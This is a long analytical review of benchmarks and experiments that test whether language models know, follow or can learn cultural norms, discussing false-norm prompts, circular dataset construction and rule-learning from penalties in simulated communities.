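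Three models with 8 to 27 billion parameters answered under different conditions. They either chose between the two responses or gave advice in their own words, and two other models compared that advice with the Atlas norm. Each cell below gives the percentage of answers that matched the Atlas, first for choosing and then for free advice.

| Information besides the situation | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
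|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9 / 43.7 | 77.8 / 40.4 | 75.9 / 51.9 |
| Country | 75.6 / 58.2 | 83.7 / 63.2 | 87.3 / 74.5 |
| Country and Atlas norm | 93.4 / 92.6 | 98.1 / 93.1 | 98.3 / 95.5 |
| Country and contradictory norm | 36.0 / 17.6 | 29.1 / 16.2 | 44.0 / 42.9 |

When Qwen had to choose between two answers, it matched the Atlas 87.3% of the time if the prompt named the country and 75.9% of the time if it didn't. A model can therefore get most of what looks like knowledge of 75 countries right without being told the country. Naming the country made a larger difference in free advice, between 14.5 and 22.8 points, probably because the Atlas answer was no longer one of two options. A multiple-choice score overstates how often these models would match the Atlas when a user asked for advice.

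When no country was named, the models' open-ended advice matched the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to 7 to 9 points. The models' advice therefore draws on some information about particular countries, but these tests don't measure whether the people who live there would agree with it. CultureLens's human annotators compared the situations with the documented norms, which they could do without being familiar with Indonesia.

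### False rules work nearly as well as true ones

All three models did worse when the prompt contained the contradictory norm than when they had no information. When they had to choose, they scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so they were following the false norm.

The models retained their knowledge of the country even when a false norm in the prompt changed their answers. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier words in a prompt, and Arif and colleagues blocked attention to the words of the false norm. Among situations that Llama had answered correctly when given the country alone, only 25.5% of its answers still matched the Atlas when the prompt included a false norm. Blocking attention to the norm raised that share to 88.9%. For Gemma, the share rose from 17.6% to 85.7%.

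How the prompt presented the false norm mattered more than whether the norm fitted the country. When the prompt simply stated the norm, 48.0% of Qwen's answers still matched the Atlas. The share was 5.0% when the prompt attributed the norm to a guide to local customs, 86.0% when it attributed the norm to hearsay, and 91.0% when the user expressed doubt. Norm datasets are themselves guides to local customs, so if a chatbot looks up a stereotype in one and passes it to a model with its source attached, a model like these will probably repeat it.

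Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 92.8% on NormAd-ETI with the rule visible, but a model that accepted every rule it read would do just as well, because the test contains no false rules. CultureLens tested smaller models, and stronger ones may reject false rules more often.

Arif and colleagues also tried to train the models to resist false norms. Training on correct answers about countries improved the models' advice by 4.5 to 11.8 points when they were given only the country, but made them even more likely to follow a false norm. Adding examples in which the answer corrects a false norm raised the share of answers that resisted one to between 85% and 93%, including for countries outside the training set, but the models then followed true norms 5 to 7 points less often than before any training.

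Resistance isn't always desirable, though, because this benchmark counts a claim as false if it contradicts the Atlas. An Egyptian user who writes that guests in her family finish everything on the plate also contradicts the Atlas, and a model with this training might correct her about her own family. Arif and colleagues warn of the same danger.

### From judging behaviour to adapting advice

Most users don't state their norms, and they rarely ask a model to judge a story. A woman who asks about a new medicine may have mentioned last week that her parents take part in every family decision about health. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models pick up such signals.

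The benchmark uses 60 imaginary people, ten from each of six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese), based on health profiles compiled by culture experts. Each person is randomly assigned to accept or reject each of their culture's values, and these values determine which norms the person follows. For instance, an Afghan norm of hesitating to ask questions rests on respect for authority and on politeness. Someone who accepts both values follows the norm, someone who rejects both avoids it, and someone who accepts only one is neutral. This design avoids assuming that everyone in a culture behaves alike, but the random combinations of values may not resemble those of real people in that culture.

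Each person had 18 earlier chatbot conversations, with explicit statements of identity removed. The models then answered 52 real health questions from online forums. GPT-5.2 wrote a checklist of how an answer should suit each person's norms and counted how many points each answer met. The follow rate covers norms the person keeps, and the avoid rate covers norms the person rejects.

| Information given to GPT-5.2 | Follow rate | Avoid rate |
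|---|---|---|
| Health question only | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| With earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| With conversations and an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| With the person's norms stated outright | 22.2% | 50.9% |

GPT-5.2 had an avoid rate of 47.3% before it knew anything about the person. Varadarajan and colleagues call this rate "stereotype resistance", but the model can hardly have been resisting a stereotype about someone whose culture it couldn't guess. More likely, as they also say, its ordinary advice rarely refers to non-Western norms and so suits people who reject those norms.

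The low follow rate is more worrying. Even with the norms spelled out, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, met only 26.7% of the points. In CultureLens, free-form advice matched a stated norm more than 90% of the time, but there the user asks the question that the norm answers. Here, a model has to notice that a norm about family decisions matters to a question about, say, a rash.

Leaving out a relevant custom may sometimes not matter much, and a doctor who mentioned every one in every answer would be tiresome. GPT-5.2 selected the questions for their relevance to the norms, wrote the checklists and scored the answers. On 50 answers, it agreed with two human annotators 64% and 62% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 74% of the time. Varadarajan and colleagues consider this good enough. It's enough to believe that models adapt little, but I wouldn't rely much on the exact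 benchmark scores.

### Telling local norms from universal ones

Knowing a norm should include knowing whom it applies to. *ScopeBench* contains 2,348 norms that its annotators accepted as specific to a culture, such as the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice. Another 975 count as universal, such as the prohibition of torture. Given only the text of the norms, 21 models each classified between 77% and 98% of them correctly. People classified 94% of a sample of 100 correctly.

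The categories are easier to tell apart than real norms would be. The universal norms come from sources such as human-rights treaties, medical ethics standards and safety benchmarks, while most of the specific ones are customs, so a model can often classify a norm by its subject or wording. The builders also discarded 23.5% of the candidates because the annotators didn't confirm the proposed label. Many of these concerned hospitality, respect for family and religious rules about food, the same subjects that etiquette datasets cover.

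The results also depended on the form of the question. GPT-4.1 classified 70% of the universal norms as specific to some culture. But when the researchers named four countries one at a time and asked whether the norm was specifically tied to each, GPT-4.1 tied only 0.2% of the universal norms to any of them. Llama 4 Maverick made few classification mistakes but tied 33% of the culture-specific norms to at least one wrong country.

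In a further test, GPT-5.5 wrote 5,671 statements that got a norm's scope wrong, and the models had to say whether each was accurate. Excluding one model that often refused to answer, the models accepted the error or added a new one in 29% to 51% of cases. Their classification accuracy did not predict their failure rate (the correlation was only 0.09).

Some of these failures are doubtful. For one type of statement, GPT-5.5 attributed a custom to a neighbouring country, and the benchmark counted accepting the statement as harmful. But people in Japan also avoid standing chopsticks upright in rice, so a model that accepted this rule as Japanese would be right. Models did much better when a statement presented a local custom as binding on everyone, failing in only 2% to 17% of cases. They seem to identify many customs as local, but are unreliable at identifying where those customs apply.

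### How much the wording changes the result

The form of the question can also change which culture a model's answers appear closest to. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 opinion-survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

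Researchers also asked the models to answer as people from particular countries would. With one published prompt, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was, on average, 6.14 times the gap between the answers of people in different countries. A prompt optimised by software for the task reduced this to 1.94 times. Even then, answers from people in another country were usually a better guide to a country's opinions than a model's imitation of it.

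Leaving out a neutral option can create a preference in the results, much as leaving "Neither" undefined distorts results on NormAd-ETI. Earlier researchers made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they forced a choice, but when they added "no preference" as an option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison between the 11 countries.

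These results concern older models and mostly opinions rather than etiquette. Rewording had little effect when Eriksson's team asked newer models to estimate how people rate everyday behaviour, so not every cultural test is this fragile. Khan and colleagues say their work doesn't make such evaluations fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and try to break their own results. For a norm benchmark, this would mean publishing scores for several wordings and answer formats, since readers can't tell from a single score how much it depends on either.

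### Which reading of a high score survives

When the prompt contains the rule, a high score on NormAd-ETI is good evidence that a model can reason from a stated rule. It is no evidence that the model would notice if the rule were false, or that it would use the rule when giving advice on something else.

When the prompt gives only the country, a model's score is best explained by recall of a published account, helped by general good manners. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected 21 of the 22 violations of Latin American gift rules without seeing the rules, which would be hard to do from manners alone if the rules are as distinctive as the builders intended. The score from a single country-only test still mixes recall with manners. Researchers can separate them by running the same stories without a country, or by using pairs such as Egypt and Cyprus, where the same story about an empty plate should get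 opposite answers.

None of these scores establishes that a model knows a country's norms, meaning what people there expect of one another. A model with that knowledge could score well, but so could one that had learned about the country only from the Atlas. Where the Atlas's description differs from what people expect, the two models would give different answers, and the second model's answer would be scored as correct.

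## Where the construction is circular, and whether a functional definition avoids it

NormAd-ETI takes both its rules and its correct answers from the Cultural Atlas, so it is fair to call its construction circular. Circular reasoning can enter a norm dataset at three points, and it causes a different problem at each.

- In the definition, a norm is whatever group G says it holds, and G is a country label or a name taken from the same text.
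- In the validation, an entry passes if it agrees with its own source or with something similar online.
- In training and testing, a model reads published accounts of customs and then gets a score for reproducing them.

The table shows where three of the datasets stand.

| Dataset | What makes something a norm of the group | What checkers compared entries with | What a model's answer has to match |
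|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd-ETI | The Cultural Atlas lists it for the country | Mostly the Atlas text and the rule | A label derived from the Atlas |
| CultureBank | Comments attribute it to the group | Related information online | Entries from the same pool of comments |
| CulturalBench | People from the region wrote it down | Their own knowledge of the region | The answer that at least four of five people gave |

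### The circle in the definition

A banknote is money because people accept it as money, and this circularity isn't usually considered a problem. Norms similarly depend partly on what members of a group believe about one another, so it makes sense to ask the members.

This defence works only if the statements come from the people whose expectations make up the norm. CulturalBench nearly meets this condition. The Atlas's Egyptian profile meets it less well, because what Egyptians say reaches the text through a researcher in Australia.

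A further problem is that a cultural group named in CultureBank may not consist of people who expect anything of one another. A language model extracts both the group and the behaviour from each comment, without a fixed list of groups. This produced 730 groups from TikTok and 1,850 from Reddit, including Californians, Asian Americans and international students. The method includes groups that country labels miss, as Shi and colleagues intended. But a student from Brazil and a student from Korea are both international students, and neither may have any view of how the other should behave at dinner.

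Because the group and the norm come from the same comment, the entry can't show whether the norm is really that group's. Suppose a Korean American in Los Angeles sees everyone she knows take off their shoes indoors, and writes that Californians do this. The entry will record it as a norm among Californians, although only her family and friends may expect it.

So the circularity in the definition is often harmless, provided the dataset builders know who is speaking and the speakers belong to a group with shared expectations.

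### The circle in the validation

A check is useful to the extent that false entries fail it more often than true ones. Suppose 80% of a dataset's entries are true, and true entries pass a check 95% of the time. If false entries pass 20% of the time, 95% of the entries that pass are true. If false entries pass 90% of the time, only 81% of the entries that pass are true, barely more than the 80% before the check.

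Most of the checks on NormAd-ETI would accept an error in the Atlas as readily as a true rule. CultureBank's traceability standard has the same weakness, because the comments that produced an entry are themselves online and could be used to confirm it.

The circularity doesn't count against any particular entry. The plate rule may be accurate, and an Egyptian family's reactions at dinner could confirm it. But the circularity leaves a gap in the evidence, which builders can fill by asking people who know the custom and can reject the proposed rule. CulturalBench's builders did this for every question, and the remaining risk is that members of a culture share an error.

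### The circle in training and testing

Shi and colleagues split the TikTok part of CultureBank into 9,402 entries for training, 1,183 for tuning and 1,169 for testing. The test entries were new to the trained model, but they came from comments under the same two hashtags as the training entries. If people who post about culture shock exaggerate in a consistent way, a model can learn the exaggeration in training and be marked correct for repeating it on the test.

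The scores measure how well a model's answers support the test entries. Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, scored 66.9 before training on CultureBank and 68.7 after two stages of that training, compared with 66.1 for GPT-4. The test is also partly circular, because a version of Mixtral wrote the questions and GPT-4 marked the answers.

How often people had repeated a claim affected scores more than the training did. All nine models scored higher on entries that summarised more than 50 statements than on entries that summarised 20 or fewer. GPT-4, for example, scored 75.8 on the first kind and 65.0 on the second. Recall of hearsay would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that the models recall hearsay, because customs that many people mention may also be real and widespread.

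Some of the evidence does not depend on the circular construction. Two human judges compared Mixtral's answers before and after training, and found the trained model more culturally aware in 36% of cases and equally good in 49%. The trained model also did better on two other cultural tasks for which it had no specific training. However, the trained models gave shorter answers with more local detail, and the judges may have been rewarding that detail, which is useful to a traveller only if it is correct.

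The construction is more circular when a language model writes the norms. In *Multi-Cultural Norm Base*, Pham, Qu and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT descriptions of situations in six cultures, with details such as the speakers' ages, their relationship and the place, and asked it for the norms that apply. ChatGPT then judged whether its norms were correct, and the researchers kept 155,929 of them. People were involved only afterwards, when native raters scored 200 norms per culture. Correctness averaged 3.83 out of 5, with British norms lowest at 3.16. The number of raters is unclear because the paper mentions one annotator per culture in its limitations section and five per norm in its appendix. Training Llama 3 on the collection raised its F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, from 72.5 to 81.0 on EtiCor. Pham and colleagues take this as proof that models trained on their norms can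 generalise across cultures. The same gain would also be expected if ChatGPT had learned manners from the kind of travel advice that EtiCor's builders collected, in which case the two datasets agree because they have a common origin.

Training on such material isn't necessarily a mistake, because the accounts may be accurate. But a score on a test drawn from the same material can't show whether they are, so it should count as a measure of recall. Survey ratings are a better test, and on those the models in Eriksson's study did much worse at telling strict societies from permissive ones.

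### What problem does the plate rule solve?

A functional definition seems to avoid this, because it doesn't start from anyone's account of Egypt. Applying it to the plate rule would mean identifying a problem that guests and hosts have without the rule. The compliment the Atlas describes is one possible function, but there are at least two others, and each of the three predicts a different reaction to Michael's empty plate.

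| What leaving food might do | How an Egyptian host would probably react to an empty plate | Is Michael's behaviour unacceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the host that the guest is full | Offer more food | No, he has only asked for another helping |
| Compliment the host on her generosity | Feel slightly less appreciated | Probably not, if he praises the food |
| Show that the guest respects local custom | Excuse a foreigner but think less of an Egyptian | Yes, if he is Egyptian |

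The function matters because the gold label "No" is right only in the last row. To find out which row is correct, a researcher would have to watch what happens when guests clear their plates, or arrange for some guests to do so. The first explanation gains support if hosts then serve more food and nobody seems bothered, but loses support if hosts are just as likely to refill plates that still have food on them.

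This is better evidence than another website that repeats the rule. But the researcher has to watch Egyptian hosts, so any test of the definition brings Egypt back into it.

It also comes back when she asks whose benefit counts. If the cook eats what the guests leave, an empty plate might delight the host but leave the cook hungry. In a poor household, a rule that every guest must leave food could protect the family's reputation but deprive the family of its next meal. To claim that the rule solves a problem, someone has to say for whom, and the cook and the host may give different answers.

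Nor does the function determine which of several workable rules is in force, as the opposite customs in Egypt and Cyprus show.

### Whose reactions count?

The remaining option is to define the norm by its enforcement and watch for sanctions. This requires deciding whose sanctions to watch, since Michael's grandmother may scold him while his friend Tom laughs at her for scolding him.

The difficulty grows when a learner observes many people and doesn't know which of them belong to the same community. Suppose it watches 100 dinners at which a guest clears the plate. In 60 of the homes, the hosts come from a community that objects, and they show it 80% of the time. In the other 40, nobody minds. The learner sees disapproval at 48 dinners and may conclude that the country has a weak norm or that people are divided, when in fact one community has a strong norm and the other has none.

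Either a person or the learner therefore has to determine a group's boundaries before the learner can infer the group's norms. This is harder for large, old or diverse groups, because their norms vary from place to place and change over time.

Sorting the households by how they react, an obvious method, is circular in the same way as the definition, except that it uses observed reactions instead of statements. If the learner puts every household that objects to empty plates into one group, its finding that members of this group object to empty plates only repeats the rule used to form the group.

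The learner could avoid the circularity by defining the groups by something other than the norm, such as who eats with whom. It could also sort households by their reactions to plates, then test whether the groups predict reactions to something else, such as shoes indoors. If they do, the groups are more than a restatement of the plate rule. However, Bicchieri's idea of a reference network suggests that no single set of groups will work for every norm, because someone may care what her neighbours think about shoes and what her colleagues think about tips.

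### Learning a rule from penalties

Researchers can avoid the boundary problem by creating the community themselves in an experiment. Because they also invent the rule, they know the correct answer without relying on anyone's description. Two studies from 2026 do this with language models. Gillian Hadfield, who helped develop the account of silly rules, co-authored both.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, placed a newcomer in a simulated café, drawn as a grid, with five to nine other agents. The newcomer has a simple task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The café also has a hidden rule, one of 50 that the researchers made up. For example:

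- Everyone must leave through the left door.
- Nobody may move on odd-numbered turns.
- The queue at the counter must form a zigzag.
- People in orange shirts leave by the left door, people in green by the bottom door and people in blue by the right door.

An agent can break the rule, but a red cross then appears on it for one turn, visible to everyone. The newcomer also loses as many points for a penalty as it earns by completing both parts of its task. At least one of the other agents doesn't know the rule, so the newcomer can learn from that agent's penalties as well as its own.

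The newcomer has 200 turns to work out the rule and writes down its current guess as it goes. The researchers then freeze the final guess and test it in new episodes, in the same café and in a different building. They arrange each episode so that the shortest route breaks the rule. The newcomer succeeds only if it completes the task without breaking the rule.

| Newcomer | Success in the same café | Success in a different building |
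|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Four smaller models | 0% to 3.3% | 0% to 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each rule | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The most informative comparison is between GPT-5.6 Sol's two results, which show that the model can nearly always follow a stated rule but often fails to discover one. The human figure is less useful because it takes the best result for each of 25 rules, with about four people attempting each. Li and colleagues included it to show that people could solve the task, not to estimate how an average person would do.

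The models learned mainly from their own penalties. Their guesses improved less after they saw someone else break the rule, and hardly at all after they saw other agents behave acceptably. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It kept this guess after seeing 173 unpunished moves that contradicted it, and dropped it only when its own move drew a penalty, which pointed to a different rule.

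This failure matters because unpunished behaviour is the evidence that would correct a false stereotype. Someone who has read that Egyptians dislike empty plates should doubt it after seeing dozens of guests clear theirs without anyone objecting. A model that learned like the ones in the café would have to clear its own plate to get that evidence.

The models also inferred rules that didn't exist. GPT-5.6 Sol classified 43% of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final guesses as additions with no basis in the real rule. In one case, Opus correctly described a queue that bends to the left but added a required exit route and several areas to avoid. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulated newcomers made similar mistakes, although they used explicit probabilities instead of a language model.

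Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17, which were variations on the same themes. Its success rate rose from zero to at most 13.7%, which it reached when the training combined choosing permitted actions with judging other agents' actions. Even then, the model barely revised its guesses after watching others. A larger model might gain more from this training.

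### Learning a rule from silence

A red cross on the offender is an unusually clear sign of disapproval. People often show it by going quiet or not inviting someone again, leaving the offender to work out why. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a sanction of this sort.

In the experiment, a small language model joins two others to discuss difficult exam questions. The established members follow one of 48 invented rules about how to write, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji, beginning with the made-up word "gramblix" or replacing "and" with "drendal". If the newcomer's message follows the rule, the others share their reasoning, which helps the newcomer answer correctly. If not, they reply only "No response." The newcomer mostly watches at first, then takes part more and more over the course of 50 questions.

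A newcomer whose memory held only its last ten discussions hardly ever followed the rule, even with a much stronger model. The researchers then added what they call a normative module, a second model that analyzes earlier discussions and edits each message before the newcomer sends it. With Gemma 4 31B as the editor, messages followed the rule 68.5% of the time on average, compared with 35.8% for Qwen3 8B and 34.5% for GPT-5 Nano.

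Compliance also varied by the type of rule. Messages followed rules about inserting a symbol or phrase 60.8% of the time, but rules about using a word an exact number of times only 17.2% of the time. These figures are approximate because the paper gives two different averages for some rules. For example, it gives 79.0% in one place and 54.5% in another for the rule about including a check mark.

The most successful of the module's four designs edited the newcomer's message to resemble the other messages, without ever trying to state the rule. It is unclear whether the newcomer learned a norm or only a style.

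To find out, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members harmless habits that nobody enforced. The modules that most often followed the real rule also copied the most habits. In one discussion, the only rule was to include the lightning bolt, but the module described the rule as also requiring another symbol and the words "side" and "velmish".

In Cialdini and his colleagues' terms, the module had treated a descriptive pattern as an injunctive norm. This was understandable, because copying everything is a safe way to avoid silence when silence doesn't reveal what went wrong. But the habits belonged to individuals, so a careful observer could have noticed that members without a particular habit still got answers.

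The researchers then gave copying a downside by limiting messages to 200 words and giving members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. According to research they cite, children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside. The models did not become more selective. With Gemma 4 31B as the editor, both correct answers and rule-following fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the apparent learning was indiscriminate imitation. Some of the drop may have occurred because the sonnets made the rule harder to find in the earlier discussions, even for a model that doesn't copy them.

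*NormGym* has a more encouraging result on imitation. Li and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an unenforced habit as well. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight. On one of the other two, it saw the other agents pausing between moves and inferred a rule about queueing and giving way, when the real rule was against using a particular door.

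The two findings are compatible. GPT-5.6 Sol is a stronger model than those that edited the messages, and the researchers tested it only on rules it had already mastered. A red cross also identifies the offending move, while silence, which is probably closer to real disapproval, follows a whole message that may contain several possible offences.

### What invented norms can show about real ones

An invented rule, such as that people in a café leave by the left door, can show whether a model can learn from enforcement. The model can't have read about the rule, so it can't succeed by recalling a published account. This separates learning from recall more cleanly than any test with real etiquette. The experimenters' rule is also the correct answer by design, which removes the circularity in validation and in training and testing.

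However, these experiments avoid the circular definition because the researchers settle the hard questions in advance. They decide who belongs to the community, and when a café rule differs between groups, each agent's shirt colour shows its group. Every member who knows the rule agrees about it, and the rule stays the same throughout. In Cairo, a newcomer would have to work out which guests and hosts belong to the same group, even though people disagree about the rules and may not say so.

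The communities may not even have norms. The other agents in the café are scripts that plan a route and have no beliefs about one another. Under Bicchieri's or Brennan's account, they follow a rule that comes with a penalty, but there is no norm because no agent expects anything of another. The café doesn't meet Leibo and his colleagues' definition either, since its penalties come from the program and not from precedent. The experiments can still test whether a model can infer a rule from sanctions, but they can't show whether it understands the expectations behind a sanction, including mistaken ones like those that kept some Saudi husbands from signing their wives up for a job service.

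The experiments also give little support to defining norms by function. The researchers deliberately chose rules with no useful purpose, so the models had to learn from reactions alone. The experiments test whether enforcement can substitute for description, and even the best models miss many of the rules.

Online forums could provide a more realistic test. Wynn and colleagues note that online communities often enforce their norms by removing or ignoring posts without explanation. A forum has real members with real expectations, a fairly clear boundary and a record of posts. Researchers could show one model the forum's written rules and another a sample of posts, with the removed ones marked, and ask both to predict which new posts will be removed. If the second model did better, enforcement would have revealed something that the written rules left out. But moderators decide which posts to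 remove, and members may disagree with them.
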